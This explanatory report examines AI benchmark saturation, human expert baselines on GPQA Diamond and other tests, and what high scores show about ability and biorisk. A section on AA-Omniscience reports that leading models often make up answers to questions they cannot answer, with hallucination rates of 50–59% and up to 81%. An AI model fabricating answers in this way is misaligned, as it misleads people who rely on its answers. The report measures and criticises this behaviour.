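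Age is one of the two most consistent predictors of saturation in the combined analysis, but on its own the trend is modest. Of the benchmarks released in the past 24 months, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than 60 months old, a difference that is not statistically significant. Tests with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the rest, but they were also older, averaging 51.5 months compared with 30.9.

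The other consistent predictor is the number of questions. Larger tests are less saturated, partly because of how the index is built: more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index. If the test in the worked example had as many questions as MMLU, the same scores of 96.3% and 94.7% would give an index of 0.70 instead of 0.96, even at the default setting. Larger tests do separate models better, but this follows from the formula for the standard error, so a survey of 60 benchmarks isn't needed to show it.

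The result for expert-curated tests is more informative because the formula does not favour them. Akhtar and colleagues mention that ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, remained unsaturated despite long exposure, possibly because specialists can write questions that only some of the best models can answer. But expert writing only delays saturation at best, since specialists also wrote GPQA Diamond, which has saturated.

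Akhtar and colleagues recommend making tests larger, replacing questions regularly, publishing error margins and setting rules in advance for when to retire a test. In their conference slides, they warn that saturation is most misleading on tests with known faults, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been resolved.

Adding questions helps separate the best models only if someone checks the answers. Humanity's Last Exam has nearly 13 times as many questions as GPQA Diamond, so its standard error is less than a third as large at the same score. But if a quarter of its questions are faulty, the highest score a model can reach may be as low as 75%, and models will bunch together below that score no matter how many questions the test has.

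## What does it mean to score above human experts?

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on GPQA Diamond. That is too close to its rivals' scores to show that it is the best model, but it is well above every published average for human experts. At least four expert averages for GPQA are in circulation, ranging from 65% to 81.3%, so the size of the gap depends on which one is used. The averages differ in who answered, which questions they answered or how mistakes were counted.

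### The human scores on GPQA

When Rein and colleagues built GPQA, they had specialists who held or were working towards a PhD in each question's field try to answer it. The specialists chose the official answer 65% of the time, or 74% if we leave out errors they recognised in hindsight as clear mistakes. Those mistakes made up about a quarter of their errors.

The 74% is useful for judging the answer key, because a specialist's acceptance of the official answer after missing the question is some evidence that the answer is right. But it is too generous to compare with a model's score, because all of the model's mistakes are counted.

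Rein and colleagues also gave the questions to people with the same level of training in other fields. These participants scored 34%, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. The usual correction for guessing lowers their score to 12%, so searching helped very little.

All three figures describe GPQA as a whole, but people often attach them to the Diamond subset. Artificial Analysis, for example, describes Diamond as the most challenging 198 questions and gives the human scores on it as 65% for specialists and 34% for non-specialists. Diamond was harder than the rest of GPQA for the non-specialists, but the specialists did much better on it. LabIndex, an online index of benchmarks, gives the specialists' score as 81.3%. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, which has collected human scores on many tests, gives 81.2% for specialists and 21.9%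 for non-specialists.

| Score | Who answered | Questions | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | Specialists in the question's field | GPQA as a whole | All errors count |
| 74% | The same specialists | GPQA as a whole | Mistakes they recognised afterwards don't count |
| 34% | Skilled people from other fields | GPQA as a whole | Web access, over 30 minutes per question |
| 81.3% | GPQA's specialists | Diamond | Their answers helped decide which questions are in Diamond |
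| 21.9% | GPQA's non-specialists | Diamond | Their answers helped decide which questions are in Diamond |
| 69.7% | Experts with PhDs whom OpenAI recruited | Diamond | OpenAI's announcement gives no number of people, time limit or pay |

### Why specialists do better on Diamond

The non-specialists scored 21.9% on Diamond, below the 25% expected from random guessing. Rein and colleagues included a question only if most non-specialists had missed it, so this score had to be low, and it doesn't show that the non-specialists knew less than someone guessing.

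Selection raises the specialists' score in the same way. Suppose a pool of 1,000 questions has an easier half, which any specialist has a 90% chance of answering correctly, and a harder half, where the chance is 40%. The average is 65%, as on GPQA. Two specialists answer every question, and the test's makers keep only those that both got right.

| | Easier half | Harder half | Both halves |
|---|---|---|---|
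| Questions in the pool | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Chance that both checkers are right | 81% | 16% | – |
| Questions kept | 405 | 80 | 485 |
| Right answers from a third specialist | 364.5 | 32 | 396.5 |

A third specialist who is no better than the two checkers will score 396.5 out of 485, or 82%, which is the fair expert baseline for the new test. The pool's average of 65% is 17 points too low because the new test leaves out most of the hard questions. The checkers' own score of 100% is too high because the test's makers removed every question the checkers missed.

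The size of the effect depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If specialists had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, the third specialist would still score 65% on average after the selection.

Diamond must include dozens of questions that an expert checker got wrong, although people usually describe it as the questions that both checkers got right. If that description were accurate, the checkers would have scored 100%. They scored 81.3%, which means that about 74 of their 396 answers (two for each of 198 questions) were wrong. The questions with wrong answers were most likely included because the checker later accepted the official answer.

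The 81.3% is close to the 82% in the example only by coincidence. The 82% is a newcomer's score, while the 81.3% comes from specialists whose own answers helped determine which questions were kept. New specialists of the same ability would probably score somewhat lower.

### OpenAI's experts

In its announcement of o1, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI reported that it had recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions and that o1 had beaten them. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1*, an excerpt from a *Nature* report, puts the experts' score at just under 70%. The blog post *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) notes that people widely quote 69.7% as a GPQA result, although the number isn't in the GPQA paper. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab attributes the figure to OpenAI's recruits.

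OpenAI added to the confusion in December 2025 by writing that when GPQA came out in November 2023, GPT-4 scored 39%, below the expert baseline of 70%. But OpenAI didn't announce its own expert comparison until September 2024.

OpenAI's experts may have been as able as GPQA's, even though they scored 69.7% rather than 81.3%. In the worked example, the score falls from 100% to 82% when new people of the same ability take the test. OpenAI's experts may also have had less time or less reason to try hard. OpenAI's announcement doesn't say how many experts took part, what fields they came from, how long they had, how much they were paid or whether they could search the web.

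It is also unclear whether o1 really beat the experts. They scored 69.7%, or 138 of 198 questions, and o1 scored 77.3%, or 153, on a single attempt. If each question got one answer from one expert, the difference between two independent scores at this level would have to be about 8.7 points to be statistically significant, and it was 7.6. Comparing the answers question by question might have settled the matter. Astra's lead over the same experts, about 53 questions, is far too large to be luck.

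The overall score also averages over large differences between subjects. o1 scored 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI didn't break down its experts' scores by subject, so o1 may have beaten the physicists easily and lost to the chemists.

### A test on which experts score 22%

Experts score much lower on the Virology Capabilities Test than on GPQA. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety designed the virology test to measure the kind of help a researcher would ask a colleague for when an experiment fails. Each question describes a situation in a virus laboratory, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

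Sixty-eight virologists contributed more than 500 questions from their own work. Other virologists reviewed and edited each one, and neither side knew who the other was. SecureBio then removed the questions that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. Testers can ask the questions in either open-ended or multiple-choice form.

*AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports a human baseline in which virologists answered only questions from the areas they said they knew best. They could use the internet, and they averaged 22.1%.

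o3's 43.8% is for the whole test, so the two scores cover different questions. To make the comparison fair, SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on the questions that person had answered. o3 did better than 94% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 37.6% on the whole test, ranked at the 81st percentile of the virologists. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6% and ranked at the 75th, so about a quarter of the virologists still beat it in their own areas.

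The 25% floor for guessing applies only when exactly one of four options is right, so a score of 22.1% isn't necessarily worse than guessing. If a question lists five statements and test-takers get credit only for marking exactly the true ones, there are 32 possible answers, and guessing earns about 3%. On an open-ended question, guessing earns almost nothing. Because the floor depends on the question format, comparing the virologists' 22.1% with the 65% of GPQA's specialists doesn't show which group knows its field better.

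The questions may simply be hard, which would explain why specialists do so badly even in their own areas. SecureBio's explanation is that each official answer is one that a few virologists agreed on, and a virologist working alone often fails to find it. Models have learned from papers, online forums and patents by hundreds of specialists, so they may be better at predicting what a group of specialists would agree on. This is plausible, because recognising a good diagnosis when a colleague suggests it is easier than thinking of it oneself.

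But experts would also score low if some official answers were wrong or were only one of several good answers. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the key, and it has begun to consider how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard. Testers could use the method behind GPQA's 74%, showing virologists the official answers to the questions they missed and counting how many they accept. If they accept most of them, the test is hard, but if they reject many, the answer key is doubtful and a model's lead comes partly from being better at guessing what the question writers had in mind.

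A low expert score also means that a model can score above experts and still get most questions wrong. o3 missed 56% of them, though a scientist who followed its advice on every question would have gone wrong less often than one who followed the average virologist in the baseline.

The test has also changed since then. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses a version with 279 questions and leaves out the 172 that need an image. Experts score 21.1% on the remaining 107. The difference from 22.1% is small, but a model's text-only score should be compared with the experts' score on the same questions.

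### How much the conditions matter

The same people can score very differently depending on the test conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 960 questions about images from ten benchmarks, varying how long participants saw the image and whether they read the question first. The table shows the average scores of 100 online participants.

| | Image shown for 0.08 seconds | Image shown for as long as the person wanted |
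|---|---|---|
| Question after the image | 66.9% | 75.8% |
| Question before the image | 68.7% | 81.0% |

Of 20 models, 13 scored higher than people tested in the hardest condition, but only 6 scored higher than people tested in the easiest. The 14-point range in human scores overstates the effect that normal differences in procedure would have, because no science exam shows its questions for only a fraction of a second. But even with unlimited viewing time, people scored 5 points higher when they knew the question in advance.

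The answer format mattered more. Kang and colleagues had cut every question to two options. When they restored the original options (two to five per question) on 192 of the questions, human scores fell by 16 to 21 points. Models' scores fell by a similar amount, so the comparison is fair only if people and models see the same options.

For long problems, time is probably the most important condition. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a competition at MIT in which about 40 strong mathematics students and specialists, in eight teams, had four and a half hours to solve 23 problems. A team that divided the problems among its members had 47 to 59 minutes of one person's time for each. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. OpenAI's o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem. Epoch AI thinks people would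 have done substantially better with more time.

Web access is easier to judge. GPQA's non-specialists and the virologists could search the internet, while testers often run models without it. If a model beats these people without web search, the result is stronger because the model was at a disadvantage.

Pay matters because long, difficult tests are tiring and participants may give up early. Epoch AI offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 to the best teams and $150 to everyone else. However, none of these comparisons measured how pay affected scores, which would require giving the same test to two similar groups for different pay.

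### The average expert, the best expert or all of them together

FrontierMath also shows how much depends on the way testers combine people's answers. o4-mini solved 5 of the 23 problems, or 22%.

| Human comparison | Score | o4-mini's result |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | Above |
| Best teams | About 26% | Below |
| Problems that at least one team solved | 35% | Below |

All three comparisons use results from the same people on the same afternoon. Epoch AI considers the average a little low because no team had a specialist in each of the four advanced areas. It considers 35% too high because the teams had eight attempts at each problem between them, while the model had one.

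Epoch AI also estimated what people would score on the full benchmark, which has fewer of the hardest problems. This adjustment raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. But it isn't reliable, because it would have given o4-mini 37% when the model actually scored 19% on the full benchmark. Today's models score far above all these figures, but in 2025 whether AI was ahead depended on the human baseline used.

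Combining experts' answers would raise the human baseline on science tests too. In the invented pool of 1,000 questions, a single specialist scores 65%, but at least one of three specialists is right on 89% of the questions, and on 96% of the 485 selected questions. A real group would score lower unless its members could always tell which of them was right. A majority vote would help little on the harder half of the pool, since most specialists miss those questions.

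The number of people tested also matters. For MATH, a set of competition problems, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists human scores from two people. A doctoral student in computer science scored 40%, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. Whether a model that scores 60% is above "human level" therefore depends on which of the two it is compared with.

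The expert score on MMLU, 89.8%, is an estimate by Hendrycks and colleagues, as no group of experts took the test itself. Where they could, they used the 95th-percentile score of real test-takers on the exams the questions came from, and they made an educated guess for the rest. Gemini Ultra's 0.2-point lead over this estimate is therefore very weak evidence that it outperforms experts.

### What studies report about their baselines

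Few studies describe these conditions. Kang and colleagues checked 101 papers that introduced benchmarks with questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit. Readers therefore can't tell how careful the human studies were. On one benchmark, V\*, the published human score is 98.95%, while participants in the *HumanVQA* study got at most 60.6% on a sample of its questions. This may be partly because they couldn't see small details in large images on their screens.

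In a 2025 conference paper, Wei and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AI evaluation more broadly. According to the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's summary, they found that existing human baselines are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to support firm comparisons between people and models. They also proposed a checklist for better baselines.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) turned this advice into a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. At a minimum, a developer should report how many people took the test, their qualifications and exact fields, their score, their time limit and the resources they could use. A full report also covers recruitment, motivation, the margin of error, the time people actually spent on a typical question and any differences between the human test and the model's.

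OpenAI's 2024 announcement would not meet the standard's minimum, since it describes the experts only as having PhDs, though it came out 11 months before the standard and concerns a general science test. Its figure of 69.7% is still probably the most relevant human score for GPQA Diamond, because it is the only one from people whose answers didn't help select the questions.

McCaslin and colleagues warn that people who have too little time, help or motivation will score too low, which can make a model look more dangerous than it is. Low human scores can also make the model look more capable than it is, and a company that wants to announce that its model beats experts has little reason to spend money on helping the experts do their best.

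### One model against many specialists

The 65% expert score on GPQA combines the results of specialists who each answered questions in their own field, such as physicists on physics and biologists on biology. A model answers the questions in every field. If a test had equal shares of physics, chemistry and biology, a physicist who scored 65% in physics and 34% in each of the other two would average 44%.

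*Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* objects that it isn't superhuman to beat a biologist at physics. The objection doesn't apply to GPQA's specialists or the virologists, who answered questions in their own fields. It may apply to OpenAI's 69.7%, since OpenAI didn't state how it assigned the questions. The post estimates that scientists would score about 55% outside their field, assuming they would score 100% within it. GPQA's figures of 34% outside the field and 65% within it suggest that both numbers are too high.

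Even within one science, a broad test favours a model that knows a bit of everything. A biologist whose speciality makes up a fifth of the biology questions might score 95% on those and 57.5% on the rest, for an average of 65%. A model that scores 80% throughout is 15 points ahead on the whole test but 15 points behind in the speciality, so the biologist is still the better one to ask for help with a problem in that area.

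Epoch AI designed its mathematics competition to reduce this advantage. FrontierMath covers more fields than any mathematician can follow, and Epoch AI mainly wanted to compare reasoning, so it chose seven problems that need little background and sixteen in fields that its participants knew. The virology test serves a similar purpose by matching questions to people, although the virology methods that people say they know well can still cover much more than their daily work.

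A specialist could do only slightly better on the Diamond questions than a model that scores 96%. But 198 questions across three sciences can include only one or two from most specialities, and none from many, so deep knowledge of one field has little effect on the score.

### What "above expert level" supports

Astra matches the official answer on about 53 more Diamond questions than the experts OpenAI recruited in 2024. It also beats the other expert baselines for GPQA, so the choice of baseline no longer changes the result. The choice mattered when models first passed the experts, because o1's score of 77% to 78% was above the baselines of 65%, 69.7% and 74% but below the 81.3% scored by GPQA's own checkers. o3 passed that last baseline seven months after OpenAI announced o1, scoring 84.1% in Vals AI's tests.

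These results compare a model with individual experts, not with experts' combined knowledge. Specialists wrote and checked the answer key, so a model gets no credit for being right where they were all wrong. *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* predicts that three experts working together would score 100%, so a perfect score would put a model level with such a group. The paper points out that the test therefore can't measure superhuman performance.

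OpenAI was similarly careful to say that the result did not make o1 more capable than someone with a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that such a person should be able to solve. The corresponding claim for o3 is that it gave the official answer to written questions about laboratory problems more often than 94% of virologists, who each worked alone in areas they had chosen, with internet access.

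## What does a near-perfect score show about a model's ability?

GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% on GPQA Diamond is good evidence that it can answer most other questions of the same kind. The standard error of a score that high on 198 questions is about 1.3 points, so Astra would probably score between 94% and 99% on a new set of equally hard questions. Its score could be lower if it had already seen some of the original questions.

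But questions like these make up a small part of scientific work. A GPQA question is a short text with four options. Its writer has already chosen the problem, supplied the necessary information and made sure that one answer is right. The model can finish in minutes, and a wrong guess is not penalized. Most scientific work lacks at least one of these features. The best models' results on tests that also lack at least one of them range from near-perfect to poor.

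### New problems

If models had only learned to pass well-known tests, they should fail on unpublished problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 such problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert could typically solve one in about a day, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer.

One problem is to calculate the Page time, a turning point in how a black hole gives up information, in a model with four spacetime dimensions. A published paper contains a similar calculation in five dimensions. The solver has to adapt its equations, write a program to solve them, and handle carefully the points where they become singular. One of the paper's authors took about a day to do this. The answer is a number, and with no options to choose from, the solver has almost no chance of guessing it.

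Chandra and colleagues gave the problems to five agents, which are models with software that lets them use tools such as a programming environment. Each agent tried every problem once with web search and once without.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 |
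| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 |

Astra's attempts with web search cost $116 in total, or a little over $2 per problem. No other agent solved the one problem it missed. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve, whereas Humanity's Last Exam excluded them, so the results should be fairly typical of such calculations.

A score of 49 out of 50 may overstate a model's ability. From a single run, it is compatible with a true success rate as low as 89%. Some contributors also used AI tools while working out their solutions, so leaks are possible.

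Astra seemed to have missed several more problems until the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions. If they rechecked only its apparent misses, the corrections could only raise its score. Still, the specialists who made the errors accepted the corrections, which is better evidence that the corrections were right than an outside reviewer's opinion would be.

The problems had new answers, but most of the methods needed to solve them were already known. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a researcher extends a known result with known techniques. The agents did nearly as well without web search, which suggests that they have memorised much of the physics literature.

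Models also only had to get the final number right. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of 106 physics problems, tests whether models can derive published results and work out what happens when the theoretical conditions change. The remaining failures on it include missing arguments and algebra mistakes.

The evidence from mathematics is stronger, because an open problem has no answer key that could leak. Chandra and colleagues list several open problems that AI agents solved in 2026. One is the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem, about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. Another is the "dying percolation conjecture", about when random connections on a grid form an infinite cluster. In some cases the people who prompted the agents had no formal mathematical training.

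Nobody could have predicted these successes from a high score on a multiple-choice test such as GPQA. Better training probably improved both. A single proof also doesn't show how often a system succeeds, as a benchmark score does. But it is hard to believe that models' high scores came only from skill at taking tests when the same generation of models can prove theorems that mathematicians could not.

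### Admitting ignorance

On GPQA, a model that doesn't know the answer does best to guess. Artificial Analysis built a test that penalises guessing, *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Its short factual questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. The model gets no answer options or tools, and the prompt tells it to answer only if it is confident.

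Another model sorts the responses into correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) and not attempted (a). The hallucination rate is then

i / (p + i + a)

This is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right. A model that always declines to answer when it doesn't have the answer would score 0%, and one that always makes something up instead would score 100%.

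Leading models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives guessing rates of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives rates of 55% for the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for the newer GPT-6.2 Astra.

The test's main score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. Opus 5.5 has a main score of 48 and a hallucination rate of 50%, which together imply that it gets about 65% of the questions right and 17% wrong. A hallucination rate of 50% therefore doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The table applies the same calculation to 1,000 questions.

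| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or no answer | Share of right answers among right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 480 | 21 | 499 | 96% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 580 | 46 | 374 | 93% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 653 | 173 | 174 | 79% |

Opus 5.5 has the most knowledge, but about one in five of its answers is wrong. Someone who can't check the answers may be better off with Argon, which has less knowledge but usually indicates when it lacks an answer.

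Models would give fewer wrong answers in ordinary use, because the test deliberately asks about obscure facts. Its makers tried the questions on many models and kept the set difficult. The rates seem to depend more on the developer than on how much a model knows. Google's two models have rates of 4% and 11%, while OpenAI's three are between 50% and 59%, so the difference probably comes from training.

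A high score on other tests does not predict a low rate of guessing. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found no reliable link between their results and Artificial Analysis' overall index, which then included GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. On their test, GPT-5 tied for the most correct answers, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%.

### Getting it right every time

A high average can also hide inconsistency. If a model has a 96.3% chance of answering each question correctly, it has only a 55% chance of getting 16 different questions right in a row.

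*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency on questions that most people find easy. The Google DeepMind exam has 544 prompts. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains that the prompts come in 136 families, each with an original question and three variations. Under the strictest rule, a model passes a family only if it answers all four versions correctly on all four tries.

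| Measure | Top five of 18 models |
|---|---|
| Prompts answered correctly on a single try | 96–98% |
| Families solved when the best of four tries counts | 100% |
| Families with every version right on every try | 85.8% on average |

The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, passed 92.4% of the families under the strict rule. The weakest of the 18 models passed far fewer, even though it could also solve almost everything with several tries.

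The gap between 97% and 86% is smaller than it would be if the errors were random. A model with an independent 3% chance of error on each answer would get 16 out of 16 right only 61% of the time, so the top models' errors must cluster in certain families. A user who finds one of these families will keep getting wrong answers there, while most other easy questions will cause no trouble.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues accepted an original question only if at least one of five models from spring 2026 got it wrong in four tries. Also, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception, which a text-only test such as GPQA does not cover. Longer reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text and symbols.

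### Long and open-ended work

GPT-6 Astra's results also vary widely on tests that are closer to a day's work.

| Test | Task | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval | Physics calculations with web search | 98% |
| GPQA Diamond | Four-option science questions | 96.3% |
| VIALS-AA | Questions about scientific images, right on all three tries | 63% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Changes to real software projects | 51% or less |

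The third score is from Artificial Analysis's *VIALS-AA* (2026), a test of 161 tasks in which models can use tools to inspect images. The last score is inferred from an October 2026 ranking, in which Artificial Analysis placed Gemini 4 Carbon second on FrontierCode 1.1 with 51%, behind Claude Opus 5.5 with 56%. Assuming the ranking already included Astra, it can't have scored above Carbon's 51%.

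Long tasks are not always harder for models than short ones. Astra did best on problems that take an expert about a day. However, each of those problems had one correct number as its answer, while a software change has to satisfy many requirements at once.

FrontierCode 2.0, the current version, has 132 tasks. It grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In Artificial Analysis's scoring, a change that fails any blocking check gets zero. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 49.1% for Fable 5.2, the best result in its comparison.

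Scores are even lower on GDP.pdf, which tests whether models can answer questions about long documents. The documents total 4,592 pages, and an answer must meet every point on a marking list. In November, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4%, about level with the best results, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). Artificial Analysis (2026) had added GDP.pdf to its index in September, when it dropped GPQA Diamond.

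Such figures can exaggerate how weak models are. If an answer has to meet ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 90% of the time, it will meet all ten only about 35% of the time. Evaluators also prefer tests that models haven't mastered, so a current index will always contain low scores. The comparison with GPQA still shows that a model can score 96% there and fail about half the tasks on a demanding test of practical work, but it doesn't measure how much worse models are at long tasks.

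Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation depends more on how people and organisations change than on what models can do. If they are right about the gap, a science test with an answer key covers the kind of work models do best.

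Reinforcement learning could plausibly make a model better at calculating than at choosing research questions, because a program can grade a calculation but not the choice of a question.

Chandra and colleagues describe something similar in physics, where agents had not yet made a notable breakthrough on their own. A calculation with a definite answer comes late in a research project, after someone has chosen a theory and found a question worth asking. In their experience, agents are poor at replacing a problem that proves too hard with an easier one that is still interesting. They also say that agents tend to focus on dull details when asked for new problems.

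Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wants.

These are mostly impressions, and Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers may have had different experiences. Open-ended work is hard to score, so it is hard to tell how large the gap is or whether it is growing.

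### How scores on different tests are related

Models that do well on one test usually do well on others. Ho and colleagues could explain 81% of the variation in scores with one number per model, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.9 between predicted and actual scores.

Across models from 2023 to 2026, scores on almost any two tests will correlate strongly, partly because larger models, more training text and longer reasoning help on most tests. Children's shoe sizes and reading scores correlate for a similar reason, since both rise with age.

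The correlation is much less useful for choosing among today's best models. Suppose their true scores on GPQA Diamond typically differ from the average by 1 point, and chance adds a typical error of 1.5 points. Then only 1² / (1² + 1.5²), or 31%, of the variation in their scores reflects ability. Even an error-free test of the same ability would correlate with these scores at only about 0.55, the square root of 0.31.

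### Linking old tests to new ones

A saturated test can still help to track progress if enough models have taken both it and a harder one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI developed from the work of Ho and colleagues, uses this overlap to put models from different years on one scale. It applies the formula from item response theory, without the chance floor, to whole benchmarks instead of single items:

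score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here b and a are the difficulty and slope of the benchmark, and θ is again the model's ability.

Suppose, for example, that both tests have a slope of 1 and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Old test | New test | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 5% | 0 |
| B | 73% | 12% | 1 |
| C | 95% | 50% | 3 |
| D | Not tested | 73% | 4 |

On the old test, A has an ability of 0 and B has an ability of 1. Under the formula, a model scores 5% when its ability is about 3 units below a test's difficulty, and 12% when it is 2 units below. A's 5% and B's 12% on the new test therefore both put its difficulty at 3. D's score of 73% means its ability is 1 unit above that, or 4, although nobody ran D on the old test.

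D would have scored about 98% on the old test, only 3 points more than C, but on the new test the gap is 23 points. On the common scale, D improved on C by as much as B improved on A. You couldn't see this from the old scores alone.

The real index estimates all abilities, difficulties and slopes together, from many tests and models. The result still depends on the overlap. If A had scored 3% on the new test instead of 5%, the test's estimated difficulty would have been about 3.5. Small errors near the bottom or top of a test can therefore distort the apparent distance between generations of models. Contamination can also distort it if it raises scores only on the old test.

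A plain average of current tests has a different problem, which is that its meaning can change whenever the tests do. On Artificial Analysis' coding index, Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 62 to 58 and Gemini 4 Carbon fell from 59 to 55 between late October and mid-November 2026. Both models' settings stayed the same, so the most likely explanation is a change in the index. In October, Artificial Analysis launched a Progress Index, which tracks models over time on one continuous scale.

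### What a common scale hides

An overall score can rise while some abilities stay the same or decline. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis' overall index but no higher on its coding index. GPT-6.2 Sol gained 2 points overall but lost 3 in coding. Artificial Analysis attributes that loss to a 14-point drop on a test of questions about code, where Sol left out key facts more often than its predecessor.

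The overall score also depends on how the index weights its parts. Avoiding false answers on AA-Omniscience counts for 5% of the index, so if GPT-6.2 Astra cut its hallucination rate from 59% to 4%, its overall score would rise by less than 3 points. For a doctor or lawyer who relies on the model's answers, that change could matter more than any other improvement in the index.

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't use fixed weights like these, but it can still assign the same ability score to two models with quite different strengths. A one-unit gain on its scale shows that a model has improved, but not whether it can now do a particular job.

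### What new tests have to give up

GPQA is a type of test that used to be easy to build. Such tests contain only text, take an expert at most a few hours, are simple to mark, and are easier for experts than for AI. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that a useful new reasoning test must lack at least one of these four properties.

| Property given up | Example |
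|---|---|
| Text only | Matching furniture parts to the steps in an assembly manual |
| Short tasks | Learning a card game over many rounds, or building a compiler |
| Easy marking | Competing for a conference's best paper award |
| Experts outperform AI | Solving open problems in mathematics |

Adding images is the simplest way to make a test harder. In one test, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled furniture parts and gave models the manual. The best models got about 40% right, and people seemed to need well under half an hour.

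Length alone may not keep a test difficult for long. Claude Mythos scored 80% on a test that fills the model's input with data it has to keep track of, while earlier models scored below 40%. Epoch AI expects tests based on long games and large software projects to stay difficult for longer.

Epoch AI suggests using existing judges for work that is hard to mark. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, the official judges marked AI solutions by the same criteria as the students' work. Journals and writing contests could do the same, though each answer would cost much more to mark than a multiple-choice answer checked by a script.

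Tests can be easy to mark even when they aren't limited by what people can already do. For example, a program can check some solutions to open mathematical problems, even though nobody knows the solutions in advance. Other tasks have no perfect score, such as making a program run faster or training another model, so AI can keep improving after it has passed people. But an open problem stops being a fresh test once someone solves it, and AI has been solving many of them.

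Results since May support the argument. TheoPhysEval has text-only problems that are even longer than those of a classic test, with answers that a program can check. Astra solved all but one of them in the first published results. On VIALS-AA, which uses images, the best models still failed more than a third of the tasks.

The old format still works for testing knowledge, which Epoch AI's argument about reasoning doesn't cover. AA-Omniscience consists of short text questions with definite answers that an expert in the field would know, and Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58% of them right. But Artificial Analysis had to remove saturated questions within a year of publishing the test.

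## What does a near-perfect score on a biology test say about risk?

Before releasing a new model, several AI developers check whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Much of this checking relies on short questions like those in GPQA, and models have saturated most public tests of this kind. A low score on such a test is good evidence that a model couldn't give much help, but a near-perfect score is much weaker evidence that it could.

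### Why a fail means more than a pass

Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 could help a novice cause serious harm. All 1,000 take a biology test with a pass mark. Ninety-nine of the 100 dangerous models pass, because a model that can guide someone through laboratory work will almost certainly know the biology in the questions. But 720 of the other 900 also pass, because a model can know the biology without being able to guide anyone through the work.

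| | Pass | Fail | All models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could help a novice cause harm | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Could not | 720 | 180 | 900 |
| Share that could | 12% | 0.6% | 10% |

Before the test, each of these models has a 10% chance of being dangerous. Passing raises that chance only to 12% (99 out of 819), while failing lowers it to 0.6% (1 out of 181).

If the harmless models improve until 99% of them pass too, a pass leaves the chance that a model is dangerous at 10%, where it started. Almost no model fails, so the saturated test can no longer help rule out danger, but a pass is not evidence of danger either.

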